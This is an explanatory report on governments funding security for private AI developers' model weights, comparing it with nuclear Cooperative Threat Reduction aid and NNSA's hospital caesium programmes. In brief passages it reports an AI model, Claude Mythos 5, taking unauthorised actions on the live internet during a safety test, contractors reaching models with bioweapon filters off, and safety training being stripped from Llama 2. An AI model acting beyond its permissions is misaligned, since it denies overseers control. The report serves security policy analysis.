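# State-funded security for AI model weights held by private companies

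## Why the owner of the weights matters

State-funded security for AI model weights is help that a government gives a private company to stop thieves from copying its most advanced AI models. The help can be money, equipment, staff, intelligence or facilities. The state that pays is the donor, and the company or government that gets the help is the recipient. Some governments already help companies on their own soil, and officials and researchers have proposed that they do more. Paying to protect a company in another country remains largely hypothetical.

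The nearest precedent is the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the United States paid from 1991 to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. The sites mostly belonged to states, whereas a government that wanted to do the same for the most capable AI models would mostly be dealing with companies, which have shareholders, competitors and security budgets of their own. A stolen model also poses quite different problems from a stolen weapon.

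### What a thief would take

A model's weights are the numbers that computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model predicts its data well. The finished weights hold the model's abilities. For a leading model, the files take up terabytes. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer.

RAND, an American research institute, singled out the weights in its 2024 study of AI theft because producing them takes all the expensive inputs: computing, data and the researchers' improvements to the method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that price, the money spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are for 2023 models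 and today's are different, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which defines how the weights fit together. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought an attacker might work it out from them.

One theft can therefore erase the lead over everyone else that the training money bought. The developer still has its own copy, its customers and the staff who will build the next model, so a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear. But this advantage may not last. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a stolen model that could do AI research by itself, better than people can, would wipe out the American lead just when it mattered most.

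Nobody can get stolen weights back. The original stays where it was, so the victim may not notice the theft for a long time, and no search could prove that the last copy is gone. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their day had leaked irreversibly by 2024, one from Meta and the other from the French company Mistral.

A developer can contain misuse of a model more easily when the model still runs on its own machines than when the weights have been stolen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from 2026 in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, because the contractors had access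 to the model but no copy of it. No one can cut off a thief's access to stolen weights, and the thief can also remove the model's trained refusals. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and once worked on Anthropic's security team, said in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

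### Five levels of protection

The protection a system needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. A system meets a level if it can probably stop the matching class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that includes | Some of what RAND's benchmark calls for |
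|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; experienced hackers firing at random | Multifactor login, basic encryption, a cloud provider's normal data-centre security |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Skilled individuals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights kept only on servers, guarded buildings, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Copy-resistant software between staff and weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
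| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Many intelligence agencies; state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of targets such a state wants most | Weights on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 attacks differ as much in the priority a state gives the target as in the skill required. RAND estimated that the top states can mount an SL4-type operation more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the few cases in which such a state commits its best people and tools to one target.

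Strong security in one area does not make up for weakness in another. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software through bribery to armed break-in, and a company with excellent encryption and one bribable engineer is still open to theft. This makes the upper levels very expensive and hard to judge. RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. RAND offered the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a statement that a company "is at SL3" is an expert's judgement, not a certification.

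RAND said that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The technical case for state assistance is that some of the knowledge about how the best state hackers work exists only inside governments.

### Where the leading developers stand

The newest assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, around the middle of the scale. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of both companies, which two people familiar with the matter placed at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3.

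Anthropic disputed the account, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to an exact rating, but it matters less for the larger question, because Anthropic conceded much the same gap in its own risk report of August 2026. According to Faisal, the company described two groups as outside the scope of its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together new "zero-days" (software flaws unknown to the vendor). It added that no frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the most capable level), including Anthropic, meets the bar of protecting against both. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so leaving out the sophisticated ones fits a rating slightly below SL3.

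Progress up the scale looks slow. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. If he was right then and the reviewers are right now, the companies have climbed less than one level in almost three years, while their models have become far more capable. Both ratings are informed guesses, though, and a company can improve a good deal within one level.

The companies have tightened their own security. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to enter the building where its most advanced AI group works. Security researchers have still got in. Harjas notes that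 the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employee accounts in July 2026, and in October Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that testers had reached Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software. Reaching an account or a chat system is some way short of taking terabytes of weights, but a patient state attacker would continue from there.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once models pass certain thresholds. These include the ability to stand in for the rare experts now needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. The company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone, since a developer that stops to strengthen its safeguards may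 fall behind others that do not. It does promise ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and announced in April that those projects had begun. On the reported ratings, Anthropic's own security is at least a full level below the one it recommends.

### Who holds the weights

The main holders of model weights in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese firms had been extracting capabilities on a large scale from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which belong to four of those companies (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The method was distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the answers of another's. Distillation doesn't involve copying the weights, so securing the weight files better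 does not prevent it. Security assistance for weights therefore addresses only part of what governments mean by AI theft.

The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was quickly catching up with the American leaders, according to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). Chinese companies often publish their weights for anyone to download, after which there is no point in guarding a particular copy. Europe has one prominent holder, Mistral, which also publishes many of its models.

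A list of released models leaves out some of the weights most worth stealing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses a model known only as "Model 2" heavily for its own work and has no plans to sell it. A foreign government deciding what to protect might not know that such a model exists.

Developers often keep their weights in another company's building. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and customers sometimes run a model on their own premises. In a rented data centre, the developer manages the accounts and encryption keys and decides who may use the weights. The cloud company runs the building, the guards and the machines, and its technicians have physical access to hardware whose contents they are not permitted to read. RAND's SL4 depends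 on hardware protections and may require changes to how data centres are set up, which a tenant cannot make alone. A donor that wanted to raise a developer to SL4 might therefore have to pay for work on the cloud company's property, possibly in a third country whose government it would also need to consult.

### Whose company, and whose money

Suppose the British government fears that Chinese intelligence will copy an American company's next model. Britain does not own the company and has no say over how it guards its weights in the United States. If the theft succeeds, the thief can use the model against British banks and hospitals as easily as against American ones. Britain could ask the company to improve its security or offer to pay for the improvements. But the company might take the money and cut its own security budget, and competitors might reasonably ask why a foreign government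 was helping one firm. The US government might also not want British specialists near the machines.

Britain would have some experience to build on, because its AI Security Institute already tests American models. In August 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. A government can test how a model behaves by giving it tasks, but to protect the weights it would have to learn where they are and how the defences work. RAND's list of attack routes includes vendors, outside equipment and access that the company has approved, so from the company's perspective, help from a foreign government would add another possible route to the weights.

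How serious these difficulties are depends on the donor's relation to the host government, which has legal authority over the company or site. The easiest case is a state helping its own company. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues for this in the United States. He compares the leading developers to private nuclear facilities that still operate like ordinary technology firms, and he wants Washington to treat security spending as a co-investment with them. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, sees the same weakness but holds that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. A state dealing with a company under its own law can pay for security, compel the company to provide it, or pay for part and compel the rest.

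When the company is based in an allied country, as in the British example, the donor government can only offer help, and either the host government or the company can refuse it. The donor and host share an interest in keeping the weights from a common adversary, which may be enough to start talks. Which case a company falls under depends on the donor. Anthropic is a domestic company for the United States, an ally's company for Britain and a rival's company for China.

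In the remaining case, a state pays to protect a rival's company, much as the United States paid to guard formerly Soviet weapons. The United States might prefer that a Chinese developer's unpublished weights stay in China rather than reach a terrorist group or criminal syndicate that nobody can deter. Helping the developer reach SL3, the level meant to stop those attackers, would make that more likely. Helping it go beyond SL3 would work against American interests, because SL4 and SL5 are meant to keep out the intelligence services of capable states, and the service a Chinese company most needs to keep out is probably American.

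## How nuclear security aid passed between governments

American aid for guarding and dismantling former Soviet weapons followed a fixed series of steps, nearly all of which took place between governments. The project to build a plutonium store at Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex in the Urals, went through every step between 1992 and 2003. After the Soviet collapse, Russian officials said they lacked secure space for material from dismantled warheads and that the shortage might slow the dismantling. American agencies could not confirm the shortage, but the Department of Defense agreed to help build the store.

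### The money and the umbrella agreement

In November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow, Congress allowed the Defense Department to spend $400 million on helping the Soviet Union and its successors to destroy, move and safeguard weapons. No one had yet chosen a project for the money. The Senate vote was 86 to 8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). Some critics called the programme foreign aid, and some argued that the Soviet Union would spend the money it saved on new weapons. Members of Congress were still raising both objections years later.

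The department could not spend money in a former Soviet state until that state had signed an umbrella agreement, which sets the legal terms for every later project. Russia signed on 17 June 1992. "SSD" in the agreement's title stands for "safe, secure, dismantlement". The main terms of the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992) were as follows.

| Subject | What the two governments agreed |
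|---|---|
| Liability | Russia gives up claims against the United States and its contractors for damage to Russian state property or harm to Russian personnel, except claims under a contract. It also takes responsibility for claims by third parties. |
| Taxes and customs | The United States and its contractors pay no Russian tax on the work, and bring in equipment without duties, licences or customs inspection. |
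| Privileges | US government employees get the same immunities as an embassy's administrative and technical staff. |
| Use and transfer | Russia uses the aid only for its stated purpose. It needs written American consent to pass the aid to anyone except an officer, employee or agent of one of the two governments. |
| Inspection | US representatives may examine how Russia uses the aid, on site "if possible", and may inspect the records until three years after the agreement ends. |
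| Ending | Either side may leave on 90 days' notice, but Russia's promises on liability, taxes, privileges and transfer continue indefinitely. |

These terms put most of the legal risk on Russia. If an American contractor's crane damaged a neighbour's house, the Russian government had to settle the neighbour's claim. Only a government could have accepted several of these terms. A company can waive its own claims, but it cannot exempt a foreign contractor from national taxes or give foreign officials immunity, so a donor that wanted the same terms at a private site would still need the host government to agree. The transfer rule also limited private firms' access to American equipment, since Russia could not give it to them without asking Washington.

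The inspection right was weaker than the others. The words "if possible" left Russia room to refuse visits, and it often did.

### From agreement to contract

Under the umbrella agreement, a ministry or agency on each side signed an implementing agreement for each area of work, with a spending limit and procedures. *Letter Dated 3 August 1992 from the Representative of the United States* (Ledogar, 1992) contains one that the Defense Department and a Russian presidential committee signed in July for destroying chemical weapons. It capped American spending at $25 million, including transport. The Americans would deliver equipment to Moscow, and the committee had six hours after hearing of its arrival to take possession and ten days to confirm that it met the specification. The committee promised to use the equipment only for destroying chemical weapons, and Defense Department representatives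 could visit up to three times a year, at 30 days' notice, to check that it did. The Department accepted no responsibility for misuse or for equipment that failed.

The United States and Russia signed a $15 million agreement on 5 October 1992 to design the Mayak fissile material store, and the United States later committed another $75 million for construction and equipment. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility* (1998), the US Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the design and hired an American engineering firm, which brought in a Russian subcontractor. Bechtel, an American construction company, won the main contract in March 1996.

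By then Russia had changed the project twice. The original site was near Tomsk, but Russia's atomic ministry could not get construction permits there and moved the project to Mayak. In 1994 Russia decided to store the containers upright instead of on their sides, which forced the engineers to redo much of the design.

The Defense Department paid a fixed price for service contracts in the recipient countries, and only after an American representative had accepted the work. This is described in *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. Paying this way protects a donor from paying for work that wasn't done, but the donor can still end up paying for a building that isn't needed.

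### Paying for the store and seeing inside it

In 1996 the Defense Department told Congress that it would pay no more than half the cost of the Mayak storage facility, or about $275 million, and that Russia was to pay the rest. In April 1998 Russian officials said they could not contribute significant sums in the future and asked the United States to finish the project. Through 1999 Russia had set aside about $45 million, less than 14 percent of the combined funding, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999).

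The department responded by cutting the project to one of the two planned buildings, with room for 25,000 containers instead of 50,000. It delayed the opening by almost three years and raised the limit on its own funding to $413 million, about 90 percent of the cost. It refused some requests from Russian officials, who had asked for about $76 million of extras, including a car wash and a bus station.

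The United States and Russia argued longer over access than over money. The Americans wanted to confirm that the plutonium entering the store at Mayak came from dismantled warheads, since they might otherwise be paying to store material that had never been in a weapon. Russia planned to reshape the metal before sending it there, which would remove some of the evidence of its origin. The Americans asked to take measurements at the reshaping plant, but Russian negotiators refused, partly because the United States was not paying for anything there. The Defense Department then decided to make such measurements a condition of any help with preparing the plutonium.

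Congress also tried to use the money as leverage by barring the department from committing its 1998 funds for Mayak until Russia agreed in principle to be transparent about the store's use. By early 1999 the negotiators had a partial draft that would let American monitors visit six times a year and check the contents of up to 120 storage shafts a year against Russian records.

A Russian state commission accepted the finished store on 10 December 2003, and Russia took over its operation and maintenance, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. The United States had spent about $335 million on design and construction, plus $69 million on containers. When GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) appeared in June 2005, the two governments still had no agreement on letting Americans see what went into the store. The United States had no reasonable assurance that Russia would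 use it only for material from dismantled weapons. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear body, expected to use only about half of the store's 3,168 storage cells, according to the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006).

At other sites the auditors found ways around the secrecy. Russia would not let Americans into its warhead stores, so Russian staff photographed the donated equipment with American cameras, including in each picture an identifier supplied by the audit team. The team then compared the photographs with its lists. In 2001 GAO concluded that the Defense Department, using audits, routine project visits and intelligence, could reasonably account for at least 95 percent of CTR aid by value. This figure refers to whether Russia and the other recipients used the aid as intended. The audit teams mostly counted equipment and did not assess whether it had made anything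 safer.

### What a single owner could settle

Nuclear security aid mostly went to sites like Mayak, apart from work such as protecting radioactive sources in hospitals. A Russian state enterprise ran the store at Mayak, and Interior Ministry troops guarded it. The Russian government, which had signed the umbrella agreement, could therefore admit the Americans, order the site to cooperate and promise to maintain what they installed, without having to persuade a board of directors or a landlord.

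State ownership also meant that the aid did not favour one Russian business over another. The plutonium store at Mayak had no private shareholders and no competitors. The private firms that benefited were mostly from the donor country. By 2005 the Defense Department was providing most CTR aid through contracts with American companies, and it had chosen five of them, including Bechtel and Raytheon, to lead most of the projects.

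The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear technology, also works through governments. It pays for most of its security assistance from its Nuclear Security Fund, which it set up in 2002. The fund relies on voluntary contributions, mainly from member states, and donors often set conditions on how the agency spends them. Each state is responsible for guarding the nuclear material on its own territory, so the agency helps only when a member state asks. A private operator that wanted help would need its government to request it. The agency has no power to order security improvements or to enter a site uninvited to make them.

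The IAEA appeals to the host because the host is a member, whereas CTR brought a former enemy's defence department to the host's sites. But donors who give through the IAEA have less control over where their money goes and no direct right to inspect the result.

### One state with several interests

Although the Russian state owned all the nuclear sites, different parts of it treated the Americans very differently. Christoff (2003), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, summed up a decade of GAO's audits for Congress. The Russian navy let the US Energy Department begin installing security systems at 41 of its 42 nuclear warhead sites within two years, while the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to 73 percent of the buildings in the weapons complex that held material usable in a bomb. As a result, the Energy Department could not improve security for hundreds of tonnes of this material.

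Aid achieved the most where both governments already wanted the same result. By 2002 the U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program had helped Russia destroy 463 submarines, bombers and missiles. An arms control treaty required Russia to reduce these forces and gave the Americans relatively open access to the work.

Maintenance was a weaker point because the Energy Department had assumed that Russia would maintain the cameras, locks and motion detectors the department installed, but Russian officials said they had no money to do so. By 2001 the department planned to spend $171 million on warranties, operating procedures and training. A recipient government can promise to maintain equipment indefinitely, but the donor has few remedies if the money runs out, since withdrawing would leave the nuclear material less secure.

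The two most expensive failures cost the United States almost $200 million between them. In 1993 Russia asked for help getting rid of heptyl, a liquid rocket fuel drained from missiles it was scrapping. American officials recalled the Russians saying that the storage tanks were full and that the commercial space programme could not use the fuel. The Defense Department spent about $95 million on a disposal plant at Krasnoyarsk. In January 2002, when the Americans were ready to test it, Russia's space agency told them nearly all the fuel had already gone to the commercial space programme. In February 2003 the department's deputy secretary approved taking the plant apart for salvage.

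Russia's commercial use of the fuel left the plant almost nothing to destroy, so it never ran. The Defense Department's inspector general traced the Americans' failure to find this out during years of construction to the implementing agreement, which neither required Russia to supply the fuel nor let American officials inspect the storage tanks. The officials had relied on Russia's good faith, and their list of risks did not include Russia using the fuel for something else. The decision made sense for Russia because the fuel was worth more in rockets than in a disposal plant. The fuel had still been removed from the missiles, so the loss to the United States was mainly financial.

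The other failure was a plant for destroying solid-fuel rocket motors, on which the department spent almost $100 million without building anything. Residents objected to the first site, at Perm, so the project moved in 1998 to Votkinsk, where residents also protested. In July 2002 Russian space officials said the land would be available by September, but the following January they reported that the regional government had refused the permit. The implementing agreement had not made Russia responsible for getting the permit, and the American managers did not list land as a risk until April 2002. The Russian government owned the missiles but evidently could not or would not make the region provide the land.

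In 2003, the Defense Department filled management posts that had been vacant since 1998, split projects into phases with a decision before each one, and began writing down each side's duties in joint plans. If either side failed to meet its obligations, the other could stop work. The Americans did so at a chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye, halting new construction from March 2004 until June, when Russia dropped its demands for unnecessary changes to a boiler house. GAO thought that such controls reduced the risk but could not eliminate it, because a recipient government could still change its goals or close a site.

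Russia let the main agreement behind the Defense Department's work there expire in June 2013, and by late 2015 cooperation had nearly stopped, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. A narrower protocol still allowed some joint work on nuclear security. By 2013 the programme had also spread to other regions, and the Defense Department was spending roughly as much outside the former Soviet Union as inside it.

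### Aid to defence firms

A small part of CTR aid did reach businesses. As part of defence conversion, the Defense Department helped Soviet weapons makers, many of which were being privatised, move into civilian products. It paid American companies to form joint ventures with them to make goods such as soft drinks and hearing aids, and it financed the Defense Enterprise Fund, which invested in such ventures. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) lists conversion as a separate category in its breakdown of the first $223 million that the department committed. Congress stopped providing new money for conversion through CTR in the mid-1990s.

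It is hard to establish whether the spending made anyone safer. The Congressional Budget Office (1999) estimated that securing the nuclear material at one Russian storage site would cost about $10 million, although even that might achieve little if the guards had to leave their posts to look for food. It saw no comparable way to predict how many weapons scientists a job-creation programme would keep from helping other countries.

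The US Defense Department did little to check whether completed Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) projects had met their aims. In early 2001 GAO staff watched an American team audit a CTR-funded business development centre in the Russian town of Reutov. The team checked about $270,000 worth of office equipment but did not assess whether the centre was meeting the programme's aims. By June 2005 the department had completed 77 CTR projects and had no system for evaluating completed projects.

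Defence conversion is a poor guide to helping an AI company protect its weights, even though it involved private owners. Its purpose was to make the recipients succeed in civilian markets, whereas a donor helping an AI company would want to protect the weights without improving the company's position against its competitors.

### Ukraine since 2022

The largest recent test of this kind of aid is in Ukraine, which has 35 nuclear facilities and other sites with nuclear or radioactive material. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, $161.3 million in extra funds to respond. The agency has used the money for security upgrades at nuclear facilities, emergency training and work against smuggling, and has passed some of it to the IAEA.

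GAO's *Ukraine* (June 2025) found two weaknesses, the first in how NNSA controlled fraud. NNSA and its contractors had taken precautions on individual contracts, and the files included photographs and serial numbers of delivered equipment. But the agency had not assessed the risk of fraud across its Ukrainian work as a whole. GAO thought it should have, because the money was moving quickly through a war zone in a country with a history of corruption, and NNSA had a record of lax contractor supervision. Checks on single contracts can show that a shipment arrived, but they are less likely to reveal a pattern across several, such as the same subcontractor overcharging on each.

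GAO also found that NNSA intended to hand some of the work over to Ukrainian organisations but had not written down how or when. NNSA officials said, correctly, that the war made planning difficult. GAO replied that the agency could revise a written plan as conditions changed, and that without one Congress had less assurance that the Ukrainians could continue the work after American support ended. The Energy Department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to require timely fraud assessments when a programme's circumstances change and to put the handover plans in writing.

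## What happened when states paid to protect private sites

NNSA, the agency behind the Ukrainian upgrades, has also paid for security inside the United States. In 2008 it began offering free protection to hospitals, blood banks and other commercial facilities that keep highly radioactive material. Many of these sites are private, their owners need the material for their work, and none had to accept the offer. An AI developer would be in much the same position, so the hospitals are a closer precedent than the plutonium store at Mayak.

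Hospitals use radioactive material in machines that treat cancer or irradiate donated blood. A single irradiator can hold well over 1,000 curies of caesium-137 (the curie is a unit of radioactivity). A thief could combine the caesium with explosives to make a dirty bomb, which would probably kill few people but could close part of a city for a long time. In a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, about 1,400 curies of caesium from an abandoned cancer-treatment machine killed four people, contaminated 85 houses and caused about $36 million of damage, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2012).

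The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state agency licenses each hospital and inspects its security. After September 2001 the NRC ordered tighter controls, including background checks, but let hospitals choose their own locks, cameras and alarms. GAO staff visited 26 medical sites, all of which had adopted the controls and been inspected. At one site, an irradiator stood on a wheeled pallet down the hall from a loading dock. At another, the lock's combination was written on the door frame. At a third, an official estimated that at least 500 people could reach the material unescorted. Staff at 15 of the 26 sites said they had little security experience and no NRC training in applying the controls.

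### A free system with a time limit

NNSA worked only at sites that asked for help. *Statement of Anne Harrington* (Harrington, 2014), given to a Senate committee on the agency's behalf, describes the procedure. Specialists assessed the site, the two sides agreed on improvements, and NNSA bought and installed them. Kits inside the irradiators slowed down anyone trying to remove the caesium, and sensors raised the alarm early enough for police to arrive before the thief had finished. Delay achieves little without an alarm, because a thief nobody has noticed can keep working. The alarms went to police or another outside centre as well as to the hospital's guards, so a guard who was helping the thief could not silence them.

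The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) paid because the sites lacked the expertise and resources to design and install security systems, according to its *Securing Domestic Radioactive Material* (2014). By spring 2012 it had spent $105 million on upgrades at 321 of the 1,503 hospitals and medical facilities it had identified as holding high-risk material. The upgrades cost an average of about $318,000 per site. NNSA expected to finish the rest by 2025, at a total cost of $608 million. Two national laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Sandia, handled almost all the money and hired private firms for much of the work. The hospitals received equipment and services instead of grants, so they had little chance to spend the aid on something else.

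Officials at 11 of the 16 sites that had received upgrades, or were receiving them, told GAO that the programme had improved their security. They may have judged it favourably because the equipment was free. Still, GAO staff saw iris scanners, tamper alarms and remote monitoring that went beyond what the NRC required.

NNSA ranked sites by how useful the material would be in a bomb, how well the site already protected it, the local threat and the distance to likely targets. But it could only upgrade hospitals that volunteered, and it saved money by upgrading several sites in one area. By March 2012 Michigan, with 36 medical sites, and Wisconsin, with 27, had received nothing. Hawaii, with five, had received about $1 million, partly because the state also held a lot of non-medical caesium and NNSA could deal with both at once.

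### Why some hospitals refused

By July 2012, 14 facilities had declined, four of them in large urban areas that NNSA considered high-risk. Together, the 14 held over 41,000 curies, nearly 30 times as much as the Goiânia machine. Nine wanted no NNSA help at all, three rejected part of the package, and two were facing bankruptcy or planning to have their material removed. These refusals matter even though 14 is small compared with 321, because a thief needs only one badly guarded site.

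NNSA covered maintenance for three to five years, at about $40,000 a year per site, including visits to check that staff were using the equipment properly. After that the hospital had to pay, which NNSA estimated would cost it about $10,000 a year. One city hospital with a 1,700-curie blood irradiator turned the offer down because of these later costs, although the local police considered it a high-risk site. Its radiation safety officer thought the existing security was adequate and said budget pressure made it hard to justify spending more.

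At the average prices, the hospital refused $318,000 worth of equipment to avoid an annual bill of about 3 percent of that sum. This was reasonable from its point of view, because the equipment would not have treated patients and the rest of the city would have borne most of the damage from a dirty bomb. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in several American industries, describes the general problem that firms have too little reason to invest in preventing a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Paying the whole purchase price does not solve this problem, because the owner must still decide whether to pay the annual bill when the warranty ends.

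Some refusals were easier to reverse. Managers at a blood bank with a 1,400-curie irradiator wanted to wait until they moved to a new building, which they planned to do within three years. GAO staff pointed out that someone could steal the machine's contents or tamper with it, and blood bank officials agreed. After GAO contacted NNSA, the blood bank volunteered.

Before installation, each hospital that accepted signed a statement that it would operate, test and maintain the system once the warranty expired, but the statement was not legally binding. Nine hospital and police officials in three states told GAO that the lack of a firm requirement limited the programme's impact. NNSA tried to judge each site's commitment before agreeing to the work, and contacted the sites every quarter to ask about the equipment. A binding contract would have protected the investment better, but it might also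 have deterred more hospitals that were already worried about upkeep.

### Keeping the assessments from the regulator

NNSA did not share its site assessments with the NRC or state inspectors. Its officials feared that hospitals would stop giving complete and candid answers if inspectors might see them. A manager who knows that a lock is faulty has a reason to tell an agency that will pay to replace it, but may want to hide the problem from an inspector.

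Withholding the assessments from inspectors plausibly made hospitals more candid, but the effect is hard to measure because there was no comparison group whose assessments were shared. The policy more clearly deprived inspectors of findings they could have learned from, as NNSA's specialists were identifying weaknesses at hospitals across the country. Many inspectors had a background in health and safety and only five days of security training. The irradiator on the wheeled pallet had reportedly raised no concerns at the site's most recent NRC inspection.

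The policy also left the two agencies with different views of security at the same hospitals. GAO argued that the NRC's controls must be too weak, because NNSA had found weaknesses at 321 sites that already met them. The NRC replied that its requirements were adequate and that two of the four problems GAO had cited were violations of them, which showed poor compliance rather than a poor rule. It also said that a regulator has to stay independent and cannot act as a consultant to the firms it licenses. That left the advising to NNSA, which, unlike the NRC, could not order a hospital to do anything.

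NNSA could still pass on general lessons without exposing individual hospitals, and it later helped the NRC write a guide to good security practice. The NRC encouraged licensees to join NNSA's programme. But more sharing might not have settled the argument about the rules, because the agencies also disagreed about which harms mattered. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that NNSA gives great weight to economic damage, such as the cost of cleaning and abandoning part of a city, while the NRC bases its security rules on deaths and radiation injuries. By 2024 the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made to it since 2012. NNSA's upgrades were still voluntary, and some protected material that the NRC's rules left vulnerable, so the government was in effect paying private owners to do what it had decided not to require.

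### From guarding the material to removing it

By June 2013 NNSA had upgraded about a quarter of the medical sites, at a total cost of $135 million. In industry, where companies use radioactive sources to inspect welds, survey oil wells and sterilise products, it had upgraded only 20 sites, for $5.5 million. Seven of these belonged to the US Department of Agriculture and accounted for $3.8 million, leaving about $1.7 million for the other 13.

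The industrial sites also needed help. GAO staff visited 33 of them for a 2014 report and found unsecured skylights at nine. Officials at seven sites said they had given people with criminal records unescorted access to the material. One company had cleared a man whose two convictions for threatening violence were missing from the background information it received. NNSA considered insiders the main threat, and cameras and thicker doors do little to stop people who have authorized access.

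At a Senate hearing in June 2014, Harrington said that NNSA had finished work on 650 of roughly 3,000 buildings with high-risk material and that tight budgets had delayed the rest, according to Jacobson's report in a trade publication. Her written testimony gives 1,742 instead of 650, apparently because it also counts buildings covered by training. She told the senators that the agency now wanted to reduce the number of places that needed guarding.

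The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has had the most success in paying for security at private sites by helping hospitals replace caesium irradiators with X-ray machines. Congress set a goal of eliminating caesium-based blood irradiators by the end of 2027, but owners could refuse. NNSA removes the old machine free of charge, a service it values at $500,000, and repays half the price of the X-ray replacement once the new machine is working (Hirsch 2025, *Office of Radiological Security*). By the end of 2025, NNSA had eliminated 389 of the 436 blood irradiators, according to the Department of Energy's 2027 budget request, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

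This offer suited hospitals better than the cameras had. The hospital gets a machine that does the job at least as well, and it no longer has any caesium to guard. Because it pays half the price, it also has a reason to choose a machine it will use. Research laboratories have been slower to accept. By July 2025, NNSA had eliminated or signed contracts to eliminate 91 percent of the country's blood irradiators but only 61 percent of its research irradiators.

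The same change of approach shaped RadSecure 100, an initiative to improve radiological security in 100 American metropolitan areas. NNSA (2025) reports that between January 2021 and the initiative's completion in July 2025, it secured 47 buildings, removed 240 devices and gave training or resources to 123 police, fire, health and emergency agencies. The figures for buildings and training measure the agency's work, but not how much harder theft became. The removals are better evidence, because removing a hospital's caesium eliminates the risk of its theft from that site. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that North Dakota had become the 14th state or territory free of high-risk amounts of caesium.

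The Department of Energy now plans to offer mostly advice, training and exercises to sites that must keep their material. It asked for $193 million for radiological security at home and abroad in 2027, down from $258 million in 2026. The department says some of the 2026 money will pay for work in 2027, so activity may fall by less than funding.

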